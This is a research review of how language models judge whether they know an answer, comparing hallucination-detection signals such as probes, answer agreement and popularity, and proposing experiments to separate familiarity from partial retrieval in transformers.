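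In the "unilateralism" example, Qwen2.5-72B could have reported "TOT" in a new conversation but answered "isolationism" again. After the researchers rejected that answer, it replied that it didn't know the word. The accessibility account can explain the first reply, because a plausible word was easy to retrieve and nothing marked it as wrong. Koriat had a similar experience with the letters from "Wason", but he could tell he hadn't yet found the name. The model's second reply is evidence against direct access, because on that account the stored word should have led it to report "TOT".

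The odds ratios are weaker evidence against direct access than this example suggests. Given the first letter, models produced nearly half of the unrecognised English words, so they had apparently stored many words in both groups. Even a perfect monitor of storage would then report "TOT" for many of the unrecognised words, and the odds ratio would be closer to 1. A more informative test would compare reports for the words that models produced when given the letter with reports for those they didn't.

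### Signals of a naming failure

Other signals did better at the simpler task of predicting whether a model would name the word at all. The table gives their AUROCs, which varied across four models and two languages. Answer entropy measures how varied a model's 20 sampled answers are, and is zero if they are all the same.

| Signal | What it requires | AUROC for naming failure |
|---|---|---|
| Answer entropy | 20 answers | 0.73–0.81 |
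| Probability of "true" for the model's own answer | One answer | 0.72–0.84 |
| Probe on activations | The definition only | 0.58–0.72 |
| Probability of "yes" | The definition only | 0.52–0.70 |
| Stated rating, using the full scale | A written rating | 0.50–0.59 |
| Failures of the other five models | Those models' answers | 0.86–0.93 |

The best signals from the model itself are available only after it has given at least one answer, and they can miss a wrong answer that the model keeps repeating. For "unilateralism", every answer was "isolationism", so the entropy was zero, which would usually be a sign that the model knows the word.

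Of the signals available before an attempt, the probability of "yes" and the probe were better than chance, but the models' ordinary stated ratings were not. Telling the models to use the full 0–100 scale and avoid round numbers hardly helped. They still used only 3–19 different values, so the ratings can't have conveyed much detail from the underlying probabilities.

But this comparison is somewhat unfair as a test of the ratings and the probability of "yes", because both came from asking whether the model could pick the word out of four options, while the AUROCs measure whether it could name the word. Since models recognised most of the words they failed to name, a high rating for one of those words may have been correct. The ratings did no better at separating the unnamed words that models recognised from those they didn't, with AUROCs of 0.48–0.56. In English, the probability of "yes"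 showed some sign of separating the two groups, but there were too few unrecognised words to be sure. No other signal separated them reliably.

The other five models' failures predicted a model's own failures better than any of its own signals did. If Llama and the smaller Qwen models all fail to name a word, Qwen2.5-72B will probably fail too. This prediction uses no information about what Qwen2.5-72B has stored, so it must rely on something the models share, such as the word's rarity or the definition's vagueness. A probe could reach an AUROC of 0.70 by detecting the same things. In Chinese, a simple classifier using features such as word frequency and length scored 0.73–0.75, also better than every probe.

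These results don't rule out self-knowledge. The other models' failures reflect many attempts at the same word, so we would expect them to predict better than one activation recorded before any attempt. That activation could still contain something specific to the model, even if it is a weaker signal. Finding out would require testing the probes on words that some models can name and others can't. Ashuach and colleagues did this with factual questions and found that a model's own activations had a small advantage. Xia and colleagues therefore recommend their probe only as a practical warning that a model may be about to give the wrong word.

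## Which signal predicts hallucination?

Researchers can predict many of a model's wrong answers from its activations, the popularity of the subject, or how much its answers vary over repeated attempts. These signals all work best when the model knows little about the subject. They often fail when the model knows the subject well and a real association leads it to a wrong answer.

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* distinguishes between associated and unassociated hallucinations. An associated hallucination is a wrong answer that depends strongly on the model's learned associations with the subject. For example, a model may complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" instead of "Honolulu" because Obama and Chicago appear together in many texts. If the model says that the little-known Brenda Johnston was born in Portland, the hallucination is unassociated, because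 nothing the model has learned about her leads to that city.

The researchers add that the same association can produce a correct answer, and give the example that Obama studied in Chicago. This example is wrong, since he taught there but studied in Los Angeles, New York and Cambridge, Massachusetts.

### Associated and unassociated hallucinations

The experiment itself did not involve cities. It used 12,293 questions about the parents, spouses and birth dates of people, which the researchers put to Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. To classify the wrong answers, they blocked attention to the subject's name, so that the rest of the model's computation could not draw on it. They then measured how much the probabilities of the next token changed, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

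D = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

P and Q are the token probabilities before and after the block, and M is their average. KL(P‖M), the sum of P × log₂(P/M) over all tokens, measures how far P is from M. If the block doesn't change the probabilities, D is 0. Suppose there are only two possible tokens. If the block changes their probabilities from 90% and 10% to 50% each, D is 0.147. If it changes them from 60% and 40% to 50% each, D is 0.007.

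The researchers counted a wrong answer as associated if its D was higher than the average D of the model's correct answers, and as unassociated otherwise. By this definition, 16% of Llama's errors and 14% of Mistral's were associated.

They then tested how well several signals distinguish each kind of error from correct answers. The table gives AUROCs.

| Signal | Llama, unassociated | Llama, associated | Mistral, unassociated | Mistral, associated |
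|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe at the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| Probe at the subject | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Probe on attention to the subject | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.52 |
| Agreement among five answers | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.62 |

The study's appendix gives slightly different Mistral figures for the subject probe and for popularity, but every signal still detects unassociated hallucinations well and associated ones poorly. For Llama, the score for the subject's popularity, measured by Wikipedia page views, falls from 0.87 on unassociated hallucinations to slightly worse than guessing on associated ones.

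A test that mixes the two kinds of error can hide this failure. In the natural mix of Llama's errors, popularity would have a respectable AUROC of about 0.81 (84% × 0.87 + 16% × 0.48).

The activations suggest why the probes behave this way. When Llama answers correctly, information about the particular person reaches the last token, so the activations there vary a lot between questions. By layer 25, their average cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction, is about 0.2 for both correct answers and associated hallucinations. It is about 0.5 for unassociated hallucinations, presumably because less information about the person reaches the last token and the shared wording of the questions has more influence on the activations. A probe can detect that this information is missing, but that doesn't help with associated hallucinations, where the information is present.

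The researchers conclude that activations mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something, and only weakly whether it is true. This resembles the accessibility account. However, popularity alone detects unassociated hallucinations almost as well as the best probe, so name familiarity could explain much of the result.

### Teaching a model to decline

The same difference appears when a model learns to refuse. The researchers trained one copy of Llama to decline 1,000 questions that had produced unassociated hallucinations and to keep its answers to 1,000 questions it had got right. On new questions, it declined 82% of those that had produced unassociated hallucinations. It declined questions that had produced associated hallucinations about as often as questions it had answered correctly (28% and 29.5%).

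Another copy of the model, trained to decline questions that had produced associated hallucinations, declined only 33% of new questions of that kind. A lack of suitable training examples therefore does not fully explain the problem.

### Obscure and famous people

Associated hallucinations made up a larger share of errors when the subject was well known. Llama answered 95% of the questions about the least popular people incorrectly, and about 1% of those errors were associated hallucinations. It answered 48% of the questions about the most popular people incorrectly, and about 29% of those errors were associated hallucinations.

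An unfamiliar name is a good predictor of a wrong answer, but a familiar name is a much weaker predictor of a right one, because the model still got nearly half of the questions about famous people wrong. Most of those errors were unassociated, so a name can be very familiar to a model even when the model has little information about who the person's mother is.

### How much the labels determine

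Part of the result follows from the labelling method. A hallucination counts as associated only if it depends on the subject more than the average correct answer does, so a detector that treats weak dependence on the subject as a sign of error is bound to miss it.

The researchers acknowledge this for attention but offer two other tests as independent evidence. Corrupting the activations at the subject's name, or at the last token, changes associated hallucinations about as much as it changes correct answers. The test at the subject's name adds little, because those activations can affect the answer only through attention, which the labels already measure.

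The method also tends to select confident errors. As the two-token example shows, blocking the name can change the probabilities more when the model strongly favoured one answer. This probably helps explain why the probability of the answer doesn't help detect associated hallucinations.

The labels explain the probes' failure less well, because the researchers trained separate probes on associated hallucinations, and these could have used any sign of error in the activations. Their AUROCs of 0.69 and 0.63 suggest that the activations contain some information about whether such an answer is true, but little that a probe can learn from 2,000 examples.

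### Planted associations

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, avoided the problem with the labels by creating the associations themselves. They invented 20,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and employer's city, and trained small models on descriptions of half of them. With probability ρ, a person had the attribute assigned to their surname, and otherwise they had a random one. The surname therefore didn't help predict an attribute at ρ = 0, but at ρ = 0.9 it gave the right one at least nine times out of ten.

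Detectors based on the model's output probabilities, its attention and its activations all became less accurate as ρ increased, and most were of little use at 0.9. The same happened when Wang and colleagues taught the invented people to SmolLM2, an existing model with 1.7 billion parameters.

They also trained models to reply "I don't know" to questions about people absent from the training text. The models gave this reply less often when the association was stronger, and models with a billion parameters did no better than those with 100 million. A model can therefore make this kind of error about someone it has never encountered if part of the name is familiar.

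In this artificial world, a confident guess from the surname is usually right, so it fits the evidence the model has. But the model's confidence doesn't help identify the people who are exceptions.

For real models, Wang and colleagues had to estimate the strength of an association. They used the overlap between the Wikipedia articles that mention the things named in a question and those that mention the things named in the model's answer:

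overlap = articles that mention both / articles that mention either

If 100 articles mention a scientist, 50 mention a university and 30 of these mention both, the overlap is 30/120, or 0.25.

On SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and two smaller open models rated their confidence higher when the overlap was greater, and gave the same answer more often over ten attempts. Wang and colleagues report that this was true even of wrong answers. On the two smaller models, they could also test detectors that need access to the model. These detectors became steadily less accurate as the overlap increased, and most were barely better than guessing in the highest of five bands. These results are correlations, but they agree with the experiment that controlled the association.

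### Familiar athletes and invented titles

A model can recognise a name almost perfectly and still give unreliable answers about the person. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* compares recognition with answer accuracy in four Polish models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. The study asked the models in Polish to identify 42 famous athletes, 42 real but obscure ones and 42 invented ones. It also tested recognition of cities, writers and musicians, but graded only the answers about athletes.

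The study measured recognition by how widely activity is spread over a layer's neurons when the model reaches the end of the question. Each neuron's share of the activity is its squared activation divided by the total:

pᵢ = aᵢ² / (a₁² + a₂² + … + aₙ²)

The inverse participation ratio measures concentration by adding up the squares of these shares. Suppose a layer has four neurons with activations of 3, 1, 1 and 1. The shares are 75%, 8.3%, 8.3% and 8.3%, and the ratio is 0.58. If all four activations are equal, it is 0.25. Dividing 1 by the ratio gives the effective number of active neurons, about 1.7 in the first case and 4 in the second. The study also used the entropy of the shares, and capped the largest 1% of activations so that a few extreme values would not dominate.

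The table gives the AUROC of the better of these two measures for separating famous athletes from invented ones. It also gives the number of famous athletes, out of 42, for whom all five of a model's answers were correct under strict and lenient marking.

| Parameters | AUROC, famous against invented | Fully correct, strict | Fully correct, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.95 | 0 | 6 |
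| 4.5 billion | 0.98 | 2 | 16 |
| 7 billion | 0.96 | 10 | 24 |
| 11 billion | 0.97 | 19 | 33 |

The smallest model already separated the names almost perfectly, but under strict marking, none of its answers about famous athletes were fully correct. Small models usually identified the person and then added false achievements, such as a world championship title that the footballer Robert Lewandowski never won. Strict marking exaggerates the problem because it could count an answer as wrong if the length limit cut it off, but accuracy also rose steeply with model size under lenient marking.

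The study chose the best layer and the better measure for each model, which would produce an AUROC of about 0.70 even with randomly shuffled labels. It also counted separation in either direction, so the AUROCs don't show that familiar names always produce more concentrated activity. Telling famous athletes from invented ones is also an easy test, and the larger models might do better on a harder one. But the measures separated famous athletes from obscure real ones just as well (0.97–1.00), so the models were not only reacting to odd-looking names.

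The spread of activity did not reliably predict which famous athletes a model would describe correctly. Probes were also inconsistent. The best scored 0.93 in the largest model, but that model was wrong about only nine athletes in the test. Another probe scored 0.58 in the smallest model.

### Recognition without refusal

The Bielik models' answers rarely reflected the information in their activations. Two-thirds of their 2,520 answers were about obscure or invented athletes, but only two answers were refusals and one was hedged. The prompt asked for a one-sentence answer, which may have made refusals less likely.

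The prompt can't be the whole explanation, because Google's Gemma 4 12B often declined with the same prompt. It refused in all five attempts for 24 of the invented athletes, 28 of the obscure ones and 7 of the famous ones. A smaller Gemma 4 model did not consistently refuse for any athlete. Whether a model declines based on familiarity therefore seems to depend on training as well as size. Known-entity features in other models could affect refusals because chat training had apparently connected them to declining, but in Bielik this connection seems to be missing or very weak.

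Even a model that declines when a name is unfamiliar will make many errors about familiar people. Under strict marking, Gemma 4 12B described only 7 of the 42 famous athletes correctly every time, consistently refused to describe another 7, and did neither for the remaining 28.

### Agreement among sampled answers

Agreement among repeated answers seems to predict errors better in the Bielik study. A measure of how much five answers varied in meaning had AUROCs of 0.78–0.87 in the three larger models. In the study of associated hallucinations, agreement had an AUROC of only 0.62.

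The two results are compatible because the Bielik figures cover all 126 athletes. Nearly all answers about obscure and invented athletes were wrong, and they also varied more. Agreement could therefore score well by separating people the model knew from people it didn't, much as it scored 0.84 on unassociated hallucinations. The study does not report how well agreement detects errors about the famous athletes alone, but it found that answers about them varied less in larger models, even when the repeated answer contained a false detail.

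Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this weakness in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They took wrong answers from four models on trivia and science questions, then sampled 15 more answers to each question. They called an error self-consistent if all 15 had the same meaning as the wrong answer. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the four models and two sets of questions.

| Signal | Wrong answer varies | Same wrong answer every time |
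|---|---|---|
| Agreement among answers | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Probability of "true" for the model's own answer | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe, trained on the same set | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Probe, trained on the other set | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |

Agreement fails to detect self-consistent errors almost by definition, so its practical value depends on how common those errors are. In Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, errors that varied became much rarer with size, while self-consistent errors stayed about as frequent or increased slightly. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a larger share of errors in larger models.

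The probes did better on self-consistent errors than the earlier probes did on associated hallucinations, where the best AUROCs were 0.69 and 0.63. One likely reason is that Tan and colleagues recorded the activation after the model had written its answer. The two kinds of error also only partly overlap. For example, a model may give the same stock answer about every person it doesn't know, which would be a self-consistent error that doesn't depend on any association with the subject.

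A model's judgment before it answers may miss the same errors that agreement misses. In Fu and colleagues' experiment, the answerability score was higher when wrong answers were more consistent.

### Popular subjects and popular answers

A model might name the wrong director for a film because the film is famous, because the director is famous, or because the two names often appear together. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Popular but Wrong*, measured all three kinds of familiarity. They asked six models for the directors of films, the performers of songs and the birthplaces of basketball players. They measured the popularity of a subject or an answer by counting the Wikipedia language editions that cover it, and how often the two appear together by counting the Wikipedia articles that mention both.

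Ni and colleagues conclude that models tend to give wrong answers that are more popular than the right ones, but the evidence is strong only for basketball. In the five open models, 69–79% of the wrong birthplaces given for basketball players were more popular than the right ones. The figures were 48–64% for film directors and 44–60% for performers, where about half would be expected if wrong answers were picked at random from the right answers to other questions. ChatGPT's wrong directors were typically less popular than the right ones, with a median of 5 language editions against 21.

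The wrong birthplaces look like sensible guesses. ChatGPT gave only about 13 different places for every 100 wrong answers, and these places were usually much better known than the right ones. If nothing else is known about a player, a large city is more likely to be right than any particular small town.

Ni and colleagues also asked what makes a model confident in a wrong answer. They measured confidence as the average probability of the answer's tokens. The table gives the range of rank correlations between confidence and each kind of popularity, controlling for the other two.

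| Popularity of | Films | Songs | Basketball |
|---|---|---|---|
| The subject | 0.05 to 0.06 | −0.01 to 0.11 | 0.16 to 0.17 |
| The answer | −0.11 to 0.31 | −0.01 to 0.21 | −0.10 to 0.10 |
| The pair | 0.18 to 0.50 | 0.14 to 0.66 | −0.10 to 0.04 |

For films and songs, confidence in a wrong answer was hardly related to the subject's popularity, but much more strongly related to the association between the subject and the answer. This fits the accessibility account's suggestion that associations that come to mind produce confidence, although that account concerns judgments made before an answer.

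The pattern disappears for basketball, perhaps because Wikipedia articles rarely mention both a player and a city. The median number of such articles was one for ChatGPT's wrong answers, which leaves little variation to measure. Ni and colleagues also stress that correlations can't establish that popularity causes overconfidence.

### Famous options in multiple-choice questions

Changing the popularity of the possible answers is a more direct test. Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, did this with 12,210 multiple-choice questions and 22 open models. They had GPT-4o propose 20 wrong answers to each question and scored their popularity by Wikipedia page views. They then made several versions of each question that differed only in the three wrong options.

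In the "popular trap" version, all three wrong options are more popular than the right one. The researchers report that models chose popular but wrong answers 66% of the time, but that figure comes from one model, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, on one of the four question sets. The average over all models and sets was 54%. The 66% figure is close to the model's error rate of 69% because any wrong choice in this version is more popular than the right one.

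The selection of questions shapes other results in the same way. Abdallah and colleagues kept only questions for which at least three wrong answers were more popular than the right one, so the right answers were mostly obscure. In their trap condition, where every wrong option is more popular than the right one, they report a strong negative correlation between choosing a popular option and being correct. This correlation would appear even if popularity had no effect on models' choices. Their correction method lowers the probability of popular options and raises accuracy in this condition from 44% to 76%, but always choosing the least popular option would score 100%. When the wrong options were random, the method added only 7 percentage points.

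Accuracy in the different versions is more informative. If famous wrong options attracted the models, they should have made more mistakes in the trap.

| Wrong options | Average accuracy of the 22 open models |
|---|---|
| Random | 42.5% |
| All more popular than the right answer | 43.8% |
| All less popular than the right answer | 43.3% |

Popularity made almost no difference on average. Abdallah and colleagues suggest that some popular options were easy to rule out because they had little to do with the question. If so, differences in plausibility may have hidden an effect of popularity.

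The paper also reports that 29% of the errors in the trap were on questions that the same model answered correctly when the wrong options were less popular. But overall accuracy was about the same in both versions, so roughly as many questions must have gone from wrong to right in the trap.

Stronger commercial models gave better evidence of a bias toward popular options. On one set of 874 questions, replacing random wrong options with popular ones lowered accuracy from 65.1% to 58.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 62.8% to 55.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 70.1% to 64.5% for o1-mini. These models may be better at ruling out options that don't fit the question, which would give popularity more influence over their choice among the rest, but the study did not test this explanation.

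The open models' confidence did not rise consistently with the popularity of the answers they chose. On the same set of questions, it averaged 0.53 for low-popularity answers, 0.57 for medium and 0.52 for high. An answer's popularity alone therefore seems to be a weaker source of overconfidence than its association with the subject.

### Signals from outside the model

Low subject popularity predicts errors about things the model hardly knows. Disagreement among the model's answers to the same question predicts these too, as well as errors about familiar subjects when the wrong answer varies. Both signals fail when an association leads the model to the same wrong answer every time. A probe is then the best of the model's own signals. Other models and documents can help with the errors that remain.

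A second model can help detect a mistake that it doesn't make itself. Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same wrong answer on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated a wrong answer. Tan and colleagues therefore gave the first model's answer to a second model, trained a probe on the second model's activations, and combined that probe's score with the score from a probe on the first model. This raised the AUROC for detecting self-consistent errors in all eight comparisons, by 0.01 to 0.08.

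A larger second model helped more. For Qwen2.5-7B on science questions, adding a Llama model with 3 billion parameters raised the AUROC from 0.825 to 0.845, and adding one with 70 billion raised it to 0.879. The 70-billion model's probe scored 0.874 without Qwen's activations, so most of the benefit probably came from the larger model's greater knowledge.

Ni and colleagues tested documents as another source of evidence. The table shows the percentage of answers each signal correctly classified as right or wrong, averaged over six models. The researchers balanced right and wrong answers only when a model's accuracy was below 25% or above 75%, so always choosing the more common verdict would score between 50% and 75%.

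| Signal | Films | Songs | Basketball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own judgment of whether it can answer | 65% | 66% | 58% |
| Popularity of the subject | 70% | 68% | 55% |
| Popularity of the answer | 68% | 63% | 61% |
| Probability of the answer | 82% | 81% | 69% |
| Agreement among answers | 79% | 84% | 67% |
| Number of articles that mention both | 88% | 87% | 62% |

The model's own judgment, the table's only measure of the feeling of knowing, was the least accurate signal for films and only slightly more accurate for songs and basketball. The number of shared articles was the most accurate signal for films and songs. Counting them is close to looking up the answer, since a film's Wikipedia article usually names its director. For the open models, correct film-director pairs typically appeared together in 11 to 24 articles, and wrong pairs in one or none.

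Models' own estimates of popularity helped less than Wikipedia counts. Adding their estimates of all three kinds of popularity to the answer's probability raised average accuracy from 77% to 79%, compared with 84% for the Wikipedia counts.

Shared articles are evidence that two things are connected, but they don't establish that the connection is the one in the question. Many articles mention both Obama and Chicago, so this signal would probably fail to flag Chicago as a wrong answer for Obama's birthplace.

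## Can familiarity and partial retrieval be told apart inside a transformer?

Familiarity and partial retrieval can probably be told apart in principle, but no experiment has yet clearly separated them. A transformer adds facts about a subject to its activations within a few layers of reading the name, and researchers look for signs of familiarity in those same activations. The signs they find may therefore reflect an early stage of retrieval. To separate the two, researchers would have to change how often a model has seen a name without changing what it can retrieve about that name.

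### The argument that familiarity is early retrieval

A sceptic could argue from three premises:

- A model begins to recall a fact by adding information about the subject to the activation at the last token of its name.
- Researchers detect known and unknown names from the activation at that same token.
- The signal is clearest in layers where the model has already added much of this information.

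The sceptic concludes that the signal for a known name may only summarise how much the model has retrieved. A name would then seem familiar because the model had retrieved a lot about it, and the cue familiarity and accessibility accounts would make the same predictions.

There is good evidence for the claim about how recall begins. Geva and colleagues tested whether the subject's name already contained the information by decoding the average of its token vectors before the first layer. Only about 4% of the top words in GPT-2, and 12% in GPT-J, were related to the subject, compared with almost half in later layers. The model therefore has to retrieve most of the information.

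Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, measured how early a model's representation of a name is sufficient for it to answer correctly. They used prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B completed correctly. They froze the activations at "Angela Merkel" at one layer, so that every later layer received the same representation of the name, and found the earliest layer at which they could do this and still get the answer "German". On average, this was layer 4.6 of 32 in Llama and layer 8.0 of 36 in Qwen.

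However, an activation can lead the model to produce "German" without encoding that answer. It may only identify Merkel, and later attention heads may supply the language. In 30% of extractions in GPT-2 and 39% in GPT-J, Geva and colleagues found a head whose own weights linked the subject to the answer. If so, the early layers recognise the name and retrieval comes later, which would favour the cue familiarity account.

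Another test by Hochman and colleagues is evidence against this sequence. They inserted the name's activation into an unrelated prompt to see whether the model could write out the full name. At the layers the model needed for its answer, this worked for only 12.9% of names in Llama and 9.1% in Qwen. The models could usually retrieve the fact without passing through a state that explicitly identified the person in question. But a name can be familiar before anyone can say whose it is, so the test doesn't rule out an early sense of familiarity.

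Researchers do read familiarity from the same token with Gemma's known-entity features. Ferrando and colleagues also chose these features using labels that depend on recall. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* has a similar problem, because its measure of recognition also measures recall. The study uses an open question about each person, since a model may recognise someone through one fact and fail to recall another, but it gives credit only for specific facts.

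A better label would depend only on exposure. *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (2026) reports that a probe can predict whether a name occurred in a model's training text, and that it works best on activations from just before the middle layers. But names in training text usually appear alongside facts, so the probe could still be detecting the facts.

The timing also fits the sceptic's argument. The known-entity features in Gemma 2 2B were clearest from about a third of the way through the network, while the names in Hochman and colleagues' experiment were ready after about 14% of the layers in Llama and 22% in Qwen. The comparison is rough because the models differ and the Gemma signal had been growing since the earliest layers.

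The three premises, if true, show only that the conclusion is possible. Frequent exposure to a name could separately produce, in the early layers, a signal that the name is known and a set of facts about its owner. The signal would then appear in the same activation as the facts without being computed from them. Researchers could test when the signal appears, whether it depends on what the question asks, and whether they can change it without changing retrieval.

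### Dependence on the relation

A signal of how familiar Presley is to the model should be the same for a question about the instrument he played and one about his childhood dentist, while a signal of retrieval should differ between the two.

One complication is that relations can be familiar too. Models have presumably seen many more questions about instruments than about dentists, and the cue familiarity account covers all the terms of a question. A fair test therefore needs at least two subjects and two relations. It also helps to convert J to log-odds, because J itself can't go above 1 or below 0:

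L = ln(J / (1 − J))

For musicians A and B, the test is whether the difference between the two relations depends on the musician:

I = [L(A, instrument) − L(A, birthplace)] − [L(B, instrument) − L(B, birthplace)]

Suppose a model has learned A's instrument but not A's birthplace, and B's birthplace but not B's instrument. If J follows what the model can retrieve, it might be 0.9 for A's instrument and 0.5 for A's birthplace, with the two values swapped for B. The log-odds of 0.9 are 2.2 and those of 0.5 are 0, so I = 2.2 − (−2.2) = 4.4. If J instead only combines how familiar the musician is with how familiar the relation is, it might be 0.9 for A's instrument and 0.5 for A's birthplace, but 0.5 and 0.1 for B's. The log-odds for instrument are then 2.2 higher than those for birthplace for both musicians, so I is 0.

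A large value of I would be strong evidence that J depends on more than the separate familiarity of the name and the relation. It still wouldn't prove retrieval, because the name may have often appeared near the word "instrument" in the training data, and the model may be responding to that familiar combination.

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, come close to this test. They varied the relation and kept familiarity low by inventing every subject, so any definite answer had to be made up. However, they didn't ask several questions about the same subject. They tested four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 15 relations, such as which country a landmark is in or who runs a company, using 200 questions for each relation.

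Their hypothesis concerns how models represent relations. For some relations, a single formula converts the vector of any subject, s, into something close to the vector of its answer:

ô = Ws + b

Lu and colleagues fitted W and b on three-quarters of a set of real subjects and answers. On the rest, they measured how much more similar ô was than s to the right answer's vector. In their examples, cosine similarity improved by 0.94 for a landmark's country and 0.62 for a company's chief executive. When the formula works well, the model may be able to produce a plausible answer for any name, even one it has never seen. For example, a model placed the invented Tedoso Hall in the United States.

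In all four models, made-up answers were more common and refusals rarer for relations that the formula fitted better, with correlations ranging from 0.58 to 0.84. If models declined only because a name was unfamiliar, the refusal rate should have been about the same for every relation. The accessibility account explains the difference more easily, since a model can produce a plausible country more readily than a plausible chief executive.

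The result also fits poorly with the two-stage model, in which an unfamiliar subject should prevent a search and so make the relation nearly irrelevant. Koriat and Levy-Sadot later allowed for automatic associations, which could explain the result but makes their model harder to test.

But these are correlations across only 15 relations, which also differ in how common they are in training text, how many possible answers they have, and what their invented names look like (a star's name doesn't look like a company's). The association remained when Lu and colleagues controlled for the length of the questions and names, and separately for how real the names seemed (partial correlations of 0.67–0.70). They measured refusals, not J, so a model's training in when to decline could also have affected the result.

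*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studies another kind of language model, but its question set suits the stricter test. The set covers 1,382 entities with exactly four relations each, including 116 people with a father, mother, spouse and sibling listed. The questions are not filtered by whether models answer them correctly, so a researcher could find people for whom a model knows one relative but not another and compare J across the questions about each person.

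### Timing across layers

In people, familiarity is thought to arise before the results of a memory search. If the same is true of a transformer, its judgment of whether it knows an answer should at first depend only on the subject of the question, and then increasingly on the particular fact being asked about.

Agarwal (2026), in *Relation Before Entity*, provides a method for studying this order. To see when the relation takes effect, he copied the activation at the final token of a prompt about France's language into a prompt about France's capital, one layer at a time. If the model then answered "French", the copied activation had changed the relation. To see when the subject takes effect, he copied from a prompt about Japan's capital and checked whether the answer became "Tokyo".

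The table shows the first layer at which each kind of copying worked reliably, meaning more than 40% of the time at two tested layers in a row.

| Model | Layers | Relation | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28 | 6 | 18 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 10 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | 16 | 32 |
| Phi-2 | 32 | 14 | 24 |

The kind of answer required is apparently present at the final token 10 to 16 layers before the answer itself. The gap depends on the threshold, and falls to 4–10 layers if copying has to work more than half the time. Information about the subject is present much earlier, at the subject's own token, where copying changed the answer 90–100% of the time in the early and middle layers.

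These intermediate layers would be a good place to look for familiarity. A researcher could train one probe on the final token to predict how often the name occurs in training text, and another to distinguish stored from missing facts about the same person. If J at first follows only the name's frequency, and the second probe starts to work several layers later, that would support a separate sense of familiarity.

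The existing results hint that this could happen. In Qwen2.5-7B, the layers that matter most for the judgment are about three-quarters of the way through the network, while in the smaller Qwen2.5-3B the answer becomes dominant at the final token at layer 32 of 36. But the models and prompts differ, and Agarwal used sentence completions, many of them about grammar, such as plurals and past tenses. No one seems to have measured both in the same model on the same questions.

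Timing alone also can't distinguish familiarity from partial retrieval. The early layers add information at the subject's token almost immediately, so there are few layers in which familiarity could come before retrieval. A model could even compute both in the same layer.

### Changing one without the other

The most convincing evidence would come from an experiment that changed familiarity without changing retrieval, or the reverse. Steering the known-entity features doesn't meet this standard, because it also changes how strongly the model attends to the name when it extracts facts. When Che and Li changed a known-entity feature by a natural amount, retrieval stayed almost the same, but so did refusals. A successful experiment would have to change J without changing the probabilities of the model's possible answers or the words that researchers can decode from the name's activation.

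Blocking retrieval while preserving familiarity is hard because a model may be able to retrieve the same fact through a different set of layers. Hochman and colleagues found a second set that could supply the fact in 80% of cases in Llama and 83% in Qwen. These alternative routes ended much later, at layer 13.9 on average in Llama and 18.1 in Qwen. If J stays high after a researcher disables the usual layers, the model may still be judging by familiarity, or it may be retrieving the fact by another route. Hochman and colleagues don't know whether models use these routes when the usual layers are intact.

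Another approach is to change what the model knows, but the change has to affect either familiarity or retrieval without affecting the other. When Fu and colleagues taught models new facts, the training exposed the models to both names and facts, so it couldn't separate familiarity from retrieval.

### A design with six cells

A researcher could combine these ideas by crossing two kinds of subject, familiar and obscure, with three retrieval outcomes: the model retrieves the right answer, a strong wrong associate, or nothing. For familiar subjects, the three cases might be Presley's instrument, Obama's birthplace for a model that retrieves Chicago, and Presley's childhood dentist. For obscure subjects, they might be a violinist whose instrument is all the model has learned about them, a footballer whose surname suggests the wrong country, and a minor official about whom the model has learned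 nothing.

The values of J below are invented to illustrate what each account predicts. They are based on the assumption that the model has stored the right answer only for the two rows where that answer comes to mind.

| Subject and what comes to mind | Cue familiarity | Accessibility | Direct access | Two-stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, right answer | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Familiar, wrong associate | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
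| Familiar, nothing | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Obscure, right answer | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Obscure, wrong associate | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Obscure, nothing | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The accounts agree in their predictions when the subject is familiar and the model retrieves the right answer, and also when the subject is obscure and the model retrieves nothing. Most ordinary trivia questions probably fall into one of these two groups, which helps explain why so many studies fit several theories at once.

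Three of the other cells are enough to separate all four accounts: the familiar subject with a wrong associate, the familiar subject with nothing, and the obscure subject with a wrong associate. In that order, cue familiarity predicts 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2; accessibility predicts 0.8, 0.2 and 0.8; direct access predicts 0.2 for all three; and the two-stage model predicts 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2. The cells with right answers are still a useful check, because without them a model that outputs "no" to everything would seem to support direct access.

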